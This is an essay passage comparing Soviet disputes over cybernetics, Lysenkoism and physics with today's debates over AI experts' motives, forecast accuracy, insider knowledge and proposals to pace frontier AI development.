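Anthropic's staff see more of AI at work than most people do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Zhou adds that Claude writes over 80 per cent of the code added to the company's repository. When Anthropic launched its research institute, it said the institute had information "that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess". If so, insiders may be better informed, but outsiders cannot check what they say.

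Customers who use AI heavily have some of this experience without being paid by an AI company. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) linked survey answers to records of how people use Claude. The people who automated the most expected AI to take on more of their tasks in the next year, and were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. High expectations are therefore not limited to employees of AI companies. However, these people may automate more because they were already optimistic.

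METR, an American non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a survey in May (METR 2026) in which respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable by March 2025 and twice as valuable by March 2026. They expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, and METR suspects this is because they had earlier findings in mind. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers worked 19 per cent more slowly with AI tools but believed they had worked about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial shows that people can misjudge their own speed despite first-hand experience.

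Anthropic's staff may have made the same mistake when they reported how much time they save. Wilmers and colleagues have some evidence against this. They followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as people adopted new tools. Company-wide, code produced per person and sales closed per salesperson also rose. Sales are harder to inflate than lines of code because customers have to pay.

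Company culture may matter as much as pay or experience. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) summarises a Washington Post article on how the chief executive, Dario Amodei, leads his staff with essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks, which employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". People who already expect powerful AI are also more likely to apply to a company that announced this expectation in its early years, so some of the gap between 91 and 39 per cent would have existed before anyone was hired. A survey of the same people before and after they joined would show how much.

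Experts outside any one company also differ from the public. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares their expectations using a 2024 survey. Rossi's *When experts and the public see AI differently* (2026) reports that the survey covered 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. Of the experts, 73 per cent were positive about AI's effect on jobs and 84 per cent about its effect on medical care, against 23 and 44 per cent of the public. The experts' optimism did not depend on trust in the industry, which was only slightly higher among them than among the public. EMARKETER reports that 55 per cent of experts and 59 per cent of adults had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly.

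### How the forecasts turned out

Comparing forecasts with results can show whose confidence was justified, whatever its source. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that only about half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Most forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about.

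The panel answered again in April and May 2026. For this round the institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gives an 80 per cent chance of such a system existing before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The question asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so panellists were partly predicting one another's opinions. Such wording can cause problems, and the institute revised an earlier report after a reader of *Introducing LEAP* objected that the institute had misreported answers about fast and slow progress.

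Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts of AI progress with results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. AI reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

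The experts' worst error concerned research mathematics. In December 2024 the median forecast of over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an unsolved problem of the rank of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had given a 7 per cent chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called that forecast "pure fantasy".

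Todd is not a neutral judge, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and his results favour people who share that outlook. He does list his own misses, including a forecast of AI companies' revenue that may prove too high. But he is generous to company leaders. By his own reckoning, what they promised in six months took six to 18. Still, their error was at most a year, while the researchers' median date for a great mathematical result was about 28 years too late if the September solution holds up.

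Short-range forecasts by people who follow the field closely have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey that forecast results for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. For a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 per cent and the result 72.6. Respondents made their largest error on a test of hacking skills, where they underestimated the result by 20 percentage points.

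Longer-range forecasts were less accurate on AI than on other subjects. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in 2025, covers 38 questions whose answers were known by the middle of that year. Overall the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute reported that respondents, "especially superforecasters", had underestimated progress in AI.

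These results are hard to explain by interest alone. If a stake in AI were the main source of error, people without one should have been the most accurate, but they were the least accurate. One reason may be a general habit of doubt. In *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot*, a former doubter blames his mistakes on trusting mainstream institutions to notice great changes, and on a bias against "futurism" that he thinks is common in academia. But people who always predict fast progress look right whenever progress is fast, and 18 months is a short test. Sceptics were also right that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment in this period. Most forecasters expected this too, and it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is slow.

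Superforecasters have since changed their minds more than the experts have. The institute asked its panel in 2025 and again in 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rate 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, and the public's only from 7.18 to 7.25. Superforecasters now expect AI to complete eight-hour programming tasks with 80 per cent reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts do. The superforecasters had not changed employers, so the most likely cause of their shift is the evidence that appeared in the intervening nine months.

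### The quarrel over motives

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Employees with shares could lose money if progress slowed, so financial self-interest alone would not predict the letter. But the letter does not prove that the signatories were disinterested. They are a self-selected group, and they asked for tools that would make it possible to slow down, which is a smaller sacrifice than slowing down.

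Kokotajlo of AI Futures is a clearer case. He left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares as a result.

Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, and the heads of rival companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, supported him. In a November essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", he proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block dangerous training. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposed a general pause.

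Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it. The accusation is plausible for some of the proposals. A trillion-dollar company can afford risk assessments and outside tests, while a small competitor may not be able to. Support from other large companies does not rebut the accusation, because they would benefit in the same way. The accusation fits the waiting period less well, because the delay would fall first on whichever company had the strongest model. That company might still accept the delay if its rivals had to observe it too.

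Even if Sacks is right about the motive, the danger may be real. A company can profit from a rule that is also necessary, and showing whether this one is necessary would take evidence about the models. Anthropic has also lost support among people who take the danger seriously, and Nolan describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. Amodei's proposal to have evaluators work inside the laboratories would help settle such arguments. If someone other than the laboratories paid them, they would have the same access as the staff without owning shares.

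## What the cases share and where they differ

Sacks called Amodei's safety plan regulatory capture, and Kitov's accusers called his network plan a slander on the army. Such accusations seldom settle much, because most of the experts had several motives and some had good arguments. Comparing the cases is more useful, since some pairs are mostly alike but differ in one important respect.

| Case | Who judged | What they had seen | What was at stake for them | Verdict | Outcome |
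|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press campaign, 1950–1954 | Journalists, a psychologist, philosophers | Mostly *Time* and one another's articles; "Materialist" had read Wiener | Safety and standing in an anti-American press | Cybernetics is a pseudo-science | Reversed in print in 1955 |
| Computer builders, 1948–1955 | Lebedev, Keldysh and colleagues | American technical literature, their own machines | Money for military computers | Build computers; comparing them with brains is absurd | Working computers, few civilian uses |
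| Defence of cybernetics, 1955 | Kitov, Sobolev, Lyapunov, Kolman | Wiener's book, military computers | A new field of research | A real science, but machines will never replace the brain | Official approval by 1961 |
| Physiology, 1950–1962 | Pavlov's followers against Bernstein | Salivating dogs; films of people moving | Posts and laboratories | Reflexes explain behaviour; Bernstein said goals and feedback do | Bernstein lost his laboratory and later regained a post |
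| Thinking machines, 1961–1968 | Kolmogorov against Berg, Ilyenkov and others | Weak programs | Mainly reputation | Possible in principle; never | Still disputed |
| National network, 1959–1970 | Ministers and generals against Kitov and Glushkov | Draft plans, few computers | Posts, budgets, control of figures | Refused or cut down | Hundreds of separate systems |
| American scare, 1961–1966 | CIA analysts against Wiesner's panel | Published Soviet plans | A task force's importance; research money | A grave threat; "a fairy story" | No Soviet national network appeared |
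| Soviet artificial intelligence, 1973–1989 | Germogen and Dmitry Pospelov, Pushkin | American laboratories, their own programs | Recognition for a new field | Programs should reason as people do | Search won at chess, and learning from examples became the main method |
| AI experts, 2025–2026 | Company staff, academics, forecasters | Staff see more of AI at work than outsiders do | Pay, shares, careers | Staff expect much faster change than the public | Progress beat most short-range forecasts |

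### Contrasts between the cases

"Materialist" and the three defenders of cybernetics had all read Wiener and appealed to the same official philosophy, yet they reached opposite verdicts in the same journal two years apart. The main change in those two years was in what an author could safely print.

The Soviet Union, Poland and China had the same official philosophy but different limits on speech, and they reached different verdicts on cybernetics. Peters records that six "Dialogues on Cybernetics" appeared in Warsaw in 1954, the year of the hostile dictionary entry in Moscow, and treated the field as worth discussing. *"Ideologically Correct" Science* (Gordin, Grunden and colleagues, 2003) reports that scientists in China had to renounce cybernetics along with Mendelian genetics during the "thought reform" campaign of the Korean War.

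Secret and public writing about computers also differed. In 1951 Soviet propagandists called American excitement about computers a "giant-scale campaign of mass delusion". In 1952 Lebedev and Keldysh secretly asked for urgent measures to catch up with American computing. In 1953, when *Voprosy filosofii* printed the article signed "Materialist", Berg asked Kitov to report on Western computing for the Defence Ministry. Gerovitch writes that this upbeat report led the ministry to set up three computation centres, all equipped with STRELA computers. The gap between public and secret opinion is strong evidence of limits on speech.

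Lebedev and Keldysh rejected the comparison with the brain in secret as well as in public. They were asking for money at the time, so their denial fits a patron's influence better than fear of the newspapers.

Some people changed sides. Kolman defended Lysenko before he defended cybernetics, and Yaroshevsky went from denouncing American computers to boasting about Soviet ones. Kolman wrote in his last years, "Sincerely deluded, I was nourished by illusions which later deceived me." If he was telling the truth, he really believed in Marxism, but that belief did not determine which sciences he would support. Limits on speech better explain Yaroshevsky's change, since he followed the official line both times.

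Ignorance also played a part in the early attacks on cybernetics. Santos Junior (2023), in *Análise histórica sobre a evolução da cibernética na União Soviética (anos 1920-1970)*, reports that Agapov and Yaroshevsky both admitted they knew almost nothing about cybernetics when they attacked it. He finds that some Soviet research centres were discussing translated parts of Wiener's book in 1949 and 1950, but the people who wrote for the public did not have this material. Kitov, who got access to it, changed his mind about the press.

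Officials in Moscow and Washington read the same plans for a Soviet computer network and drew opposite conclusions. Soviet ministers knew that they were blocking the network, while the CIA's analysts saw only the published promises. The contrast mainly shows that experts can be misled when others control the evidence, even in a country with a free press. Self-interest explains it less well, because Wiesner's panel reached a verdict that did not serve the interests of several members.

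Almost everyone in the Soviet disputes, whether attacking or defending cybernetics, agreed that existing machines did not think. Berg still held this view in the 1960s, when he ran the official programme. He also said that machines would never think, though nobody required him to. Sincere belief explains the persistence of this opinion better than censorship does. The weakness of the machines also explains it, and for most of the period people would have said the same things for either reason. Only a claim about all future machines, such as Berg's, helps distinguish sincere belief from a response to weak machines.

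### Genetics, physics and the computer

Cybernetics was one of several sciences attacked in Stalin's last years, and the others fared very differently. The best-known illustration is the brothers Nikolai Vavilov, a geneticist who starved to death in prison in 1943, and Sergei Vavilov, a physicist who became president of the Academy of Sciences in 1945. Kojevnikov (2019), in *President of Stalin's Academy*, calls the comparison a cliché and points out that even Politburo members had convicts among their closest relatives. The fates of genetics and physics are better evidence than those of the two brothers.

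Usefulness to the state was not enough to protect a science. Historians often say that physics survived because the state needed it for the atomic bomb, but genetics was not safe even though the country was desperate for food. About six million people died in the famine of 1932–1933 and about two million in the one after the war, according to *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019). Hunger helped Lysenko, who promised new crop varieties in two or three years, while geneticists promised them in four or five. He also promoted vernalization, chilling the seeds of winter crops so that farmers could sow them in spring. In 1929 several specialists advised thorough tests before farms adopted the method widely, but the government ordered its immediate use in 1931.

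By 1935 vernalization had proved extremely laborious and sometimes harmful, because it made seeds less likely to germinate. Lysenko blamed enemies, and in 1938 he became president of the agricultural academy. After the war he promised Stalin a wheat that would yield 15,000 kilograms a hectare, about twenty times the usual harvest. In August 1948 he announced to the academy that the Central Committee had approved his report. Only eight of the 56 speakers had defended genetics, and three of them recanted at once. The authorities dismissed 127 university teachers that autumn, 66 of them professors.

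Physicists faced a similar threat. *Time* reported soon after Lysenko's victory that *Literaturnaya gazeta* had begun to bring them into line as well, and officials were preparing a conference on physics for March 1949. Stalin called it off and told Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the bomb project, to "leave them in peace", according to The American Spectator's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1995). Soviet physicists did not test a bomb until that August, so officials had learned what the theory could do from the American bomb. Vizgin (1999), in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism*, argues that physicists used the weapons project to protect modern theories from philosophers. Physics never had its own Lysenko, but many physicists still spent time in the camps, as Physics World notes.

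Nikolai Krementsov, a historian of Stalinist science, argues that if the Cold War had depended on biological weapons, the geneticists would probably have survived and the Academy's physicists might have been purged. Kojevnikov gives more credit to the physicists' skill, or luck, in Stalinist politics. Gordin and colleagues warn that such cases usually have more causes than were needed to produce the outcome, which is a good reason not to choose between the two explanations. Krementsov's argument also leaves unexplained why the state's need for food did not protect the geneticists.

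The difference probably lies in how quickly and clearly failure shows. A failed bomb test is obvious at once, and Stalin himself would have had to face the Americans without a bomb. A harvest takes months and depends on rain, soil and labour, so a bad one does not show which theory was wrong. Statistics can separate these causes, but Lysenko rejected statistics. The people reporting to him also had reason to fear admitting failure, and those who went hungry had no say over who ran the academy. SSRC's *Warning signs authoritarian constraints on scientific inquiry in the recent past* notes that the regime's preference for practical science sometimes led it to back pseudoscientists like Lysenko. High stakes can make officials more willing to believe a promise if nobody can check it quickly.

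Computing was between the two. Defence scientists calculated missile trajectories independently at two institutions, so a wrong result was likely to come to light. Officials could see that the machines worked, so the machines were politically safe. Wiener's theory had no such protection, because engineers kept telling their patrons that they did not need it. Physicists had said that they did need relativity and quantum mechanics. A field was therefore protected if scientists could persuade officials that it was necessary, and nobody made that case for Wiener's theory until Kitov and Sobolev did.

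Gordin and colleagues find similar patterns elsewhere. In Nazi Germany the advocates of an "Aryan" physics lost to Werner Heisenberg and others who offered the regime weapons. Physicists had less protection in China. In 1964 Mao Zedong told philosophers that matter is infinitely divisible, and physicists, many of whom had worked on the hydrogen bomb, built a theory of particles inside the proton. Radicals still criticised some of these physicists during the Cultural Revolution, and the physicists could not present their theory at an international meeting in Beijing.

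The same distinction helps explain what happened to Glushkov's network. Better planning was important to the Soviet state, but the lack of a network never showed up as a failure on a particular day, and the ministers who blocked it did not suffer from the waste. Some of today's disputes about AI can be settled quickly, like bomb tests, but others are more like harvests. A computer can check a proof within hours. It takes far longer to find out whether AI will raise economic growth for decades or escape human control, and in the meantime people's worldviews and employers have more influence on what they conclude.

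### The Soviet claims in late 2026

The claim that a machine cannot produce anything new no longer holds for results. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In December Anthropic posted Claude's answer to the invariant subspace problem, which had also been open for decades. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that the model built a previously unknown counterexample.

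A defender of the Soviet view could say that these proofs only recombine mathematics that people wrote. That is partly true, but it is also true of most human proofs, so by that standard almost no mathematics would be new. The stronger version of the view is that every achievement belongs to the machine's designers. Its defenders would now have to credit Anthropic's staff with proofs that none of them knew beforehand. Nobody can refute this version, but it doesn't help predict what machines will do.

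Kolmogorov's views have held up well. He suggested that a mathematician has a vague guess first and that a machine might then work it out exactly. Alpöge's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), is similar. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Kolmogorov also said that a system able to discuss science or literature sensibly would count as thinking. Such systems now exist, so anyone who denies that machines think has to reject his definition.

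Dneprov's Professor Zarubin held that even the best imitation of thinking is not thinking. Results cannot settle this, because he granted that the imitation might be perfect. His example of translation without understanding is weaker now, because language models can also answer questions about the sentences they translate. No test score affects Kolman's argument that symbols mean something only to a person who reads them. Ilyenkov said that intelligence belongs to people who speak and work together, and models did become capable by learning from what such people wrote. But his view of intelligence does not support his conclusion that it is a mistake to ask whether a machine thinks.

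Glushkov told the 1962 conference that a machine could become cleverer than a person or a group but never cleverer than humanity as a whole. It is too early to judge this claim. The Riemann hypothesis counts against him on one problem, because the world's mathematicians had failed to prove it for 167 years. But Claude had learned from their work, and one of them was guiding Claude.

Planning by computer needs a separate verdict because its promise had several parts. The arithmetic proved possible. Balancing a plan for 10,000 products would have taken a STRELA more than five years, but takes about three seconds on a computer that does 100 billion multiplications a second. A national data network was also possible, as other countries later showed. But nobody has shown that these would make a planned economy work well. Planners would still depend on managers' figures and need an agreed goal.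 Better AI may catch some false reports, but managers can also use it to write more convincing ones.

Berg promised that computers would solve the problem of planning but said they would never think. By 2026, contrary to his expectations, they had come much closer to matching the results of human thought than to running an economy.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A person with a bad motive may still be right. "Materialist" was correct that the computers of 1953 did only what programmers told them, and his question about who would buy an automatic factory's goods is still a good one. A theory shaped by doctrine can also turn out well. Gordin and colleagues note that the Chinese physicists' theory, which followed Mao's remark, was essentially compatible with the theory of quarks that physicists everywhere later accepted.

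A critic's motives help a reader decide how much his opinion should count as evidence. Suppose a competent critic who is free to speak would praise a sound theory 80 times in 100 and an unsound one 20 times. His praise multiplies the odds that the theory is sound by 80/20, or four. Now suppose a journalist would condemn an American theory 95 times in 100 whether it was sound or not. His attack multiplies the odds by 95/95, or one, so the reader should not count it for or against the theory. Ten Soviet articles copied from one another should together count no more than the original.

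People whose predictions came true are also easier to admire. A judge in 1985 would have rated Berg above Kolmogorov, because programs then translated badly and lost to chess masters. Judgments made in 2026 are provisional too, especially on supply planning. Some Soviet enthusiasts were also wrong. Kitov, Berg and Lyapunov made premature promises about supply planning, and Kartsev, who argued well about memory, thought that no machine would write a novel. It is fairer to judge people by their reasons. Lenov was wrong about chess, but he gave a calculation that others could check, whereas Zarubin's appeal to living matter could not be checked.

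Stalin's Soviet Union is a poor guide to open societies. Gordin and colleagues compare it with the United States in the McCarthy years, when anti-communists hunted for disloyal citizens. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, lost his security clearance in 1954, and universities fired staff who refused to sign loyalty oaths. But few American scientists suffered state violence for their scientific views. Today's AI researchers can publish their disagreements and change employers, and outsiders can test the models that companies sell.

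Fear is only one of the pressures on experts, however, and the others can exist without a dictatorship. Gerovitch suggests seeing Stalinist science as a variety of Cold War science, because scientists in both countries depended on military money and worked under secrecy. The Point makes the stronger general claim that "expertise is not organized neutrally". Peters, following the historian Loren Graham, finds that Soviet science did better with Stalin's money than with the somewhat greater freedom Khrushchev allowed. If that is right, freedom to speak does not remove the influence of whoever pays for the laboratories. The comparison is therefore more useful for questions about funding and access than for questions about fear.

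The word "ideology" usually refers to other people's beliefs. The New Republic's *How the Cold War Defined Scientific Freedom* describes how American psychological warfare contrasted communist orthodoxy with free Western science, with Lysenko as its best example. Siegelbaum, in *Lysenkoism in Biology*, considers Lysenko's victory less typical of Soviet science than people think. Writers still use the story for different purposes. The Irish Times column *West in danger of repeating Soviet ideological assault on science* uses it against "wokeism" and critical theory. Borinskaya and colleagues report that in 2014 a former student of Lysenko published a book in Russia, with support from the Ministry of Culture, that calls geneticists national traitors.

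Editors on both sides of the Cold War also cut the other side's beliefs out of technical books. Panov removed comparisons between people and machines from an American book on computers. When the American Mathematical Society translated the Soviet survey of mathematics whose introduction had caused argument in 1954, it left out the passages criticising mathematics under capitalism. Both had a fair case that they were removing propaganda and keeping the science.

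Judging these debates fairly means examining the people who turned out to be right as closely as those who were wrong. Kitov and Sobolev worked in military computing and stood to gain from the field they defended. Kolmogorov ended his lecture by praising materialism, and his confidence that a mind can be built from any suitable material was as much a worldview as Ilyenkov's belief that thought is social. People who expect powerful AI and people who doubt it also have worldviews and employers that can affect their judgment.
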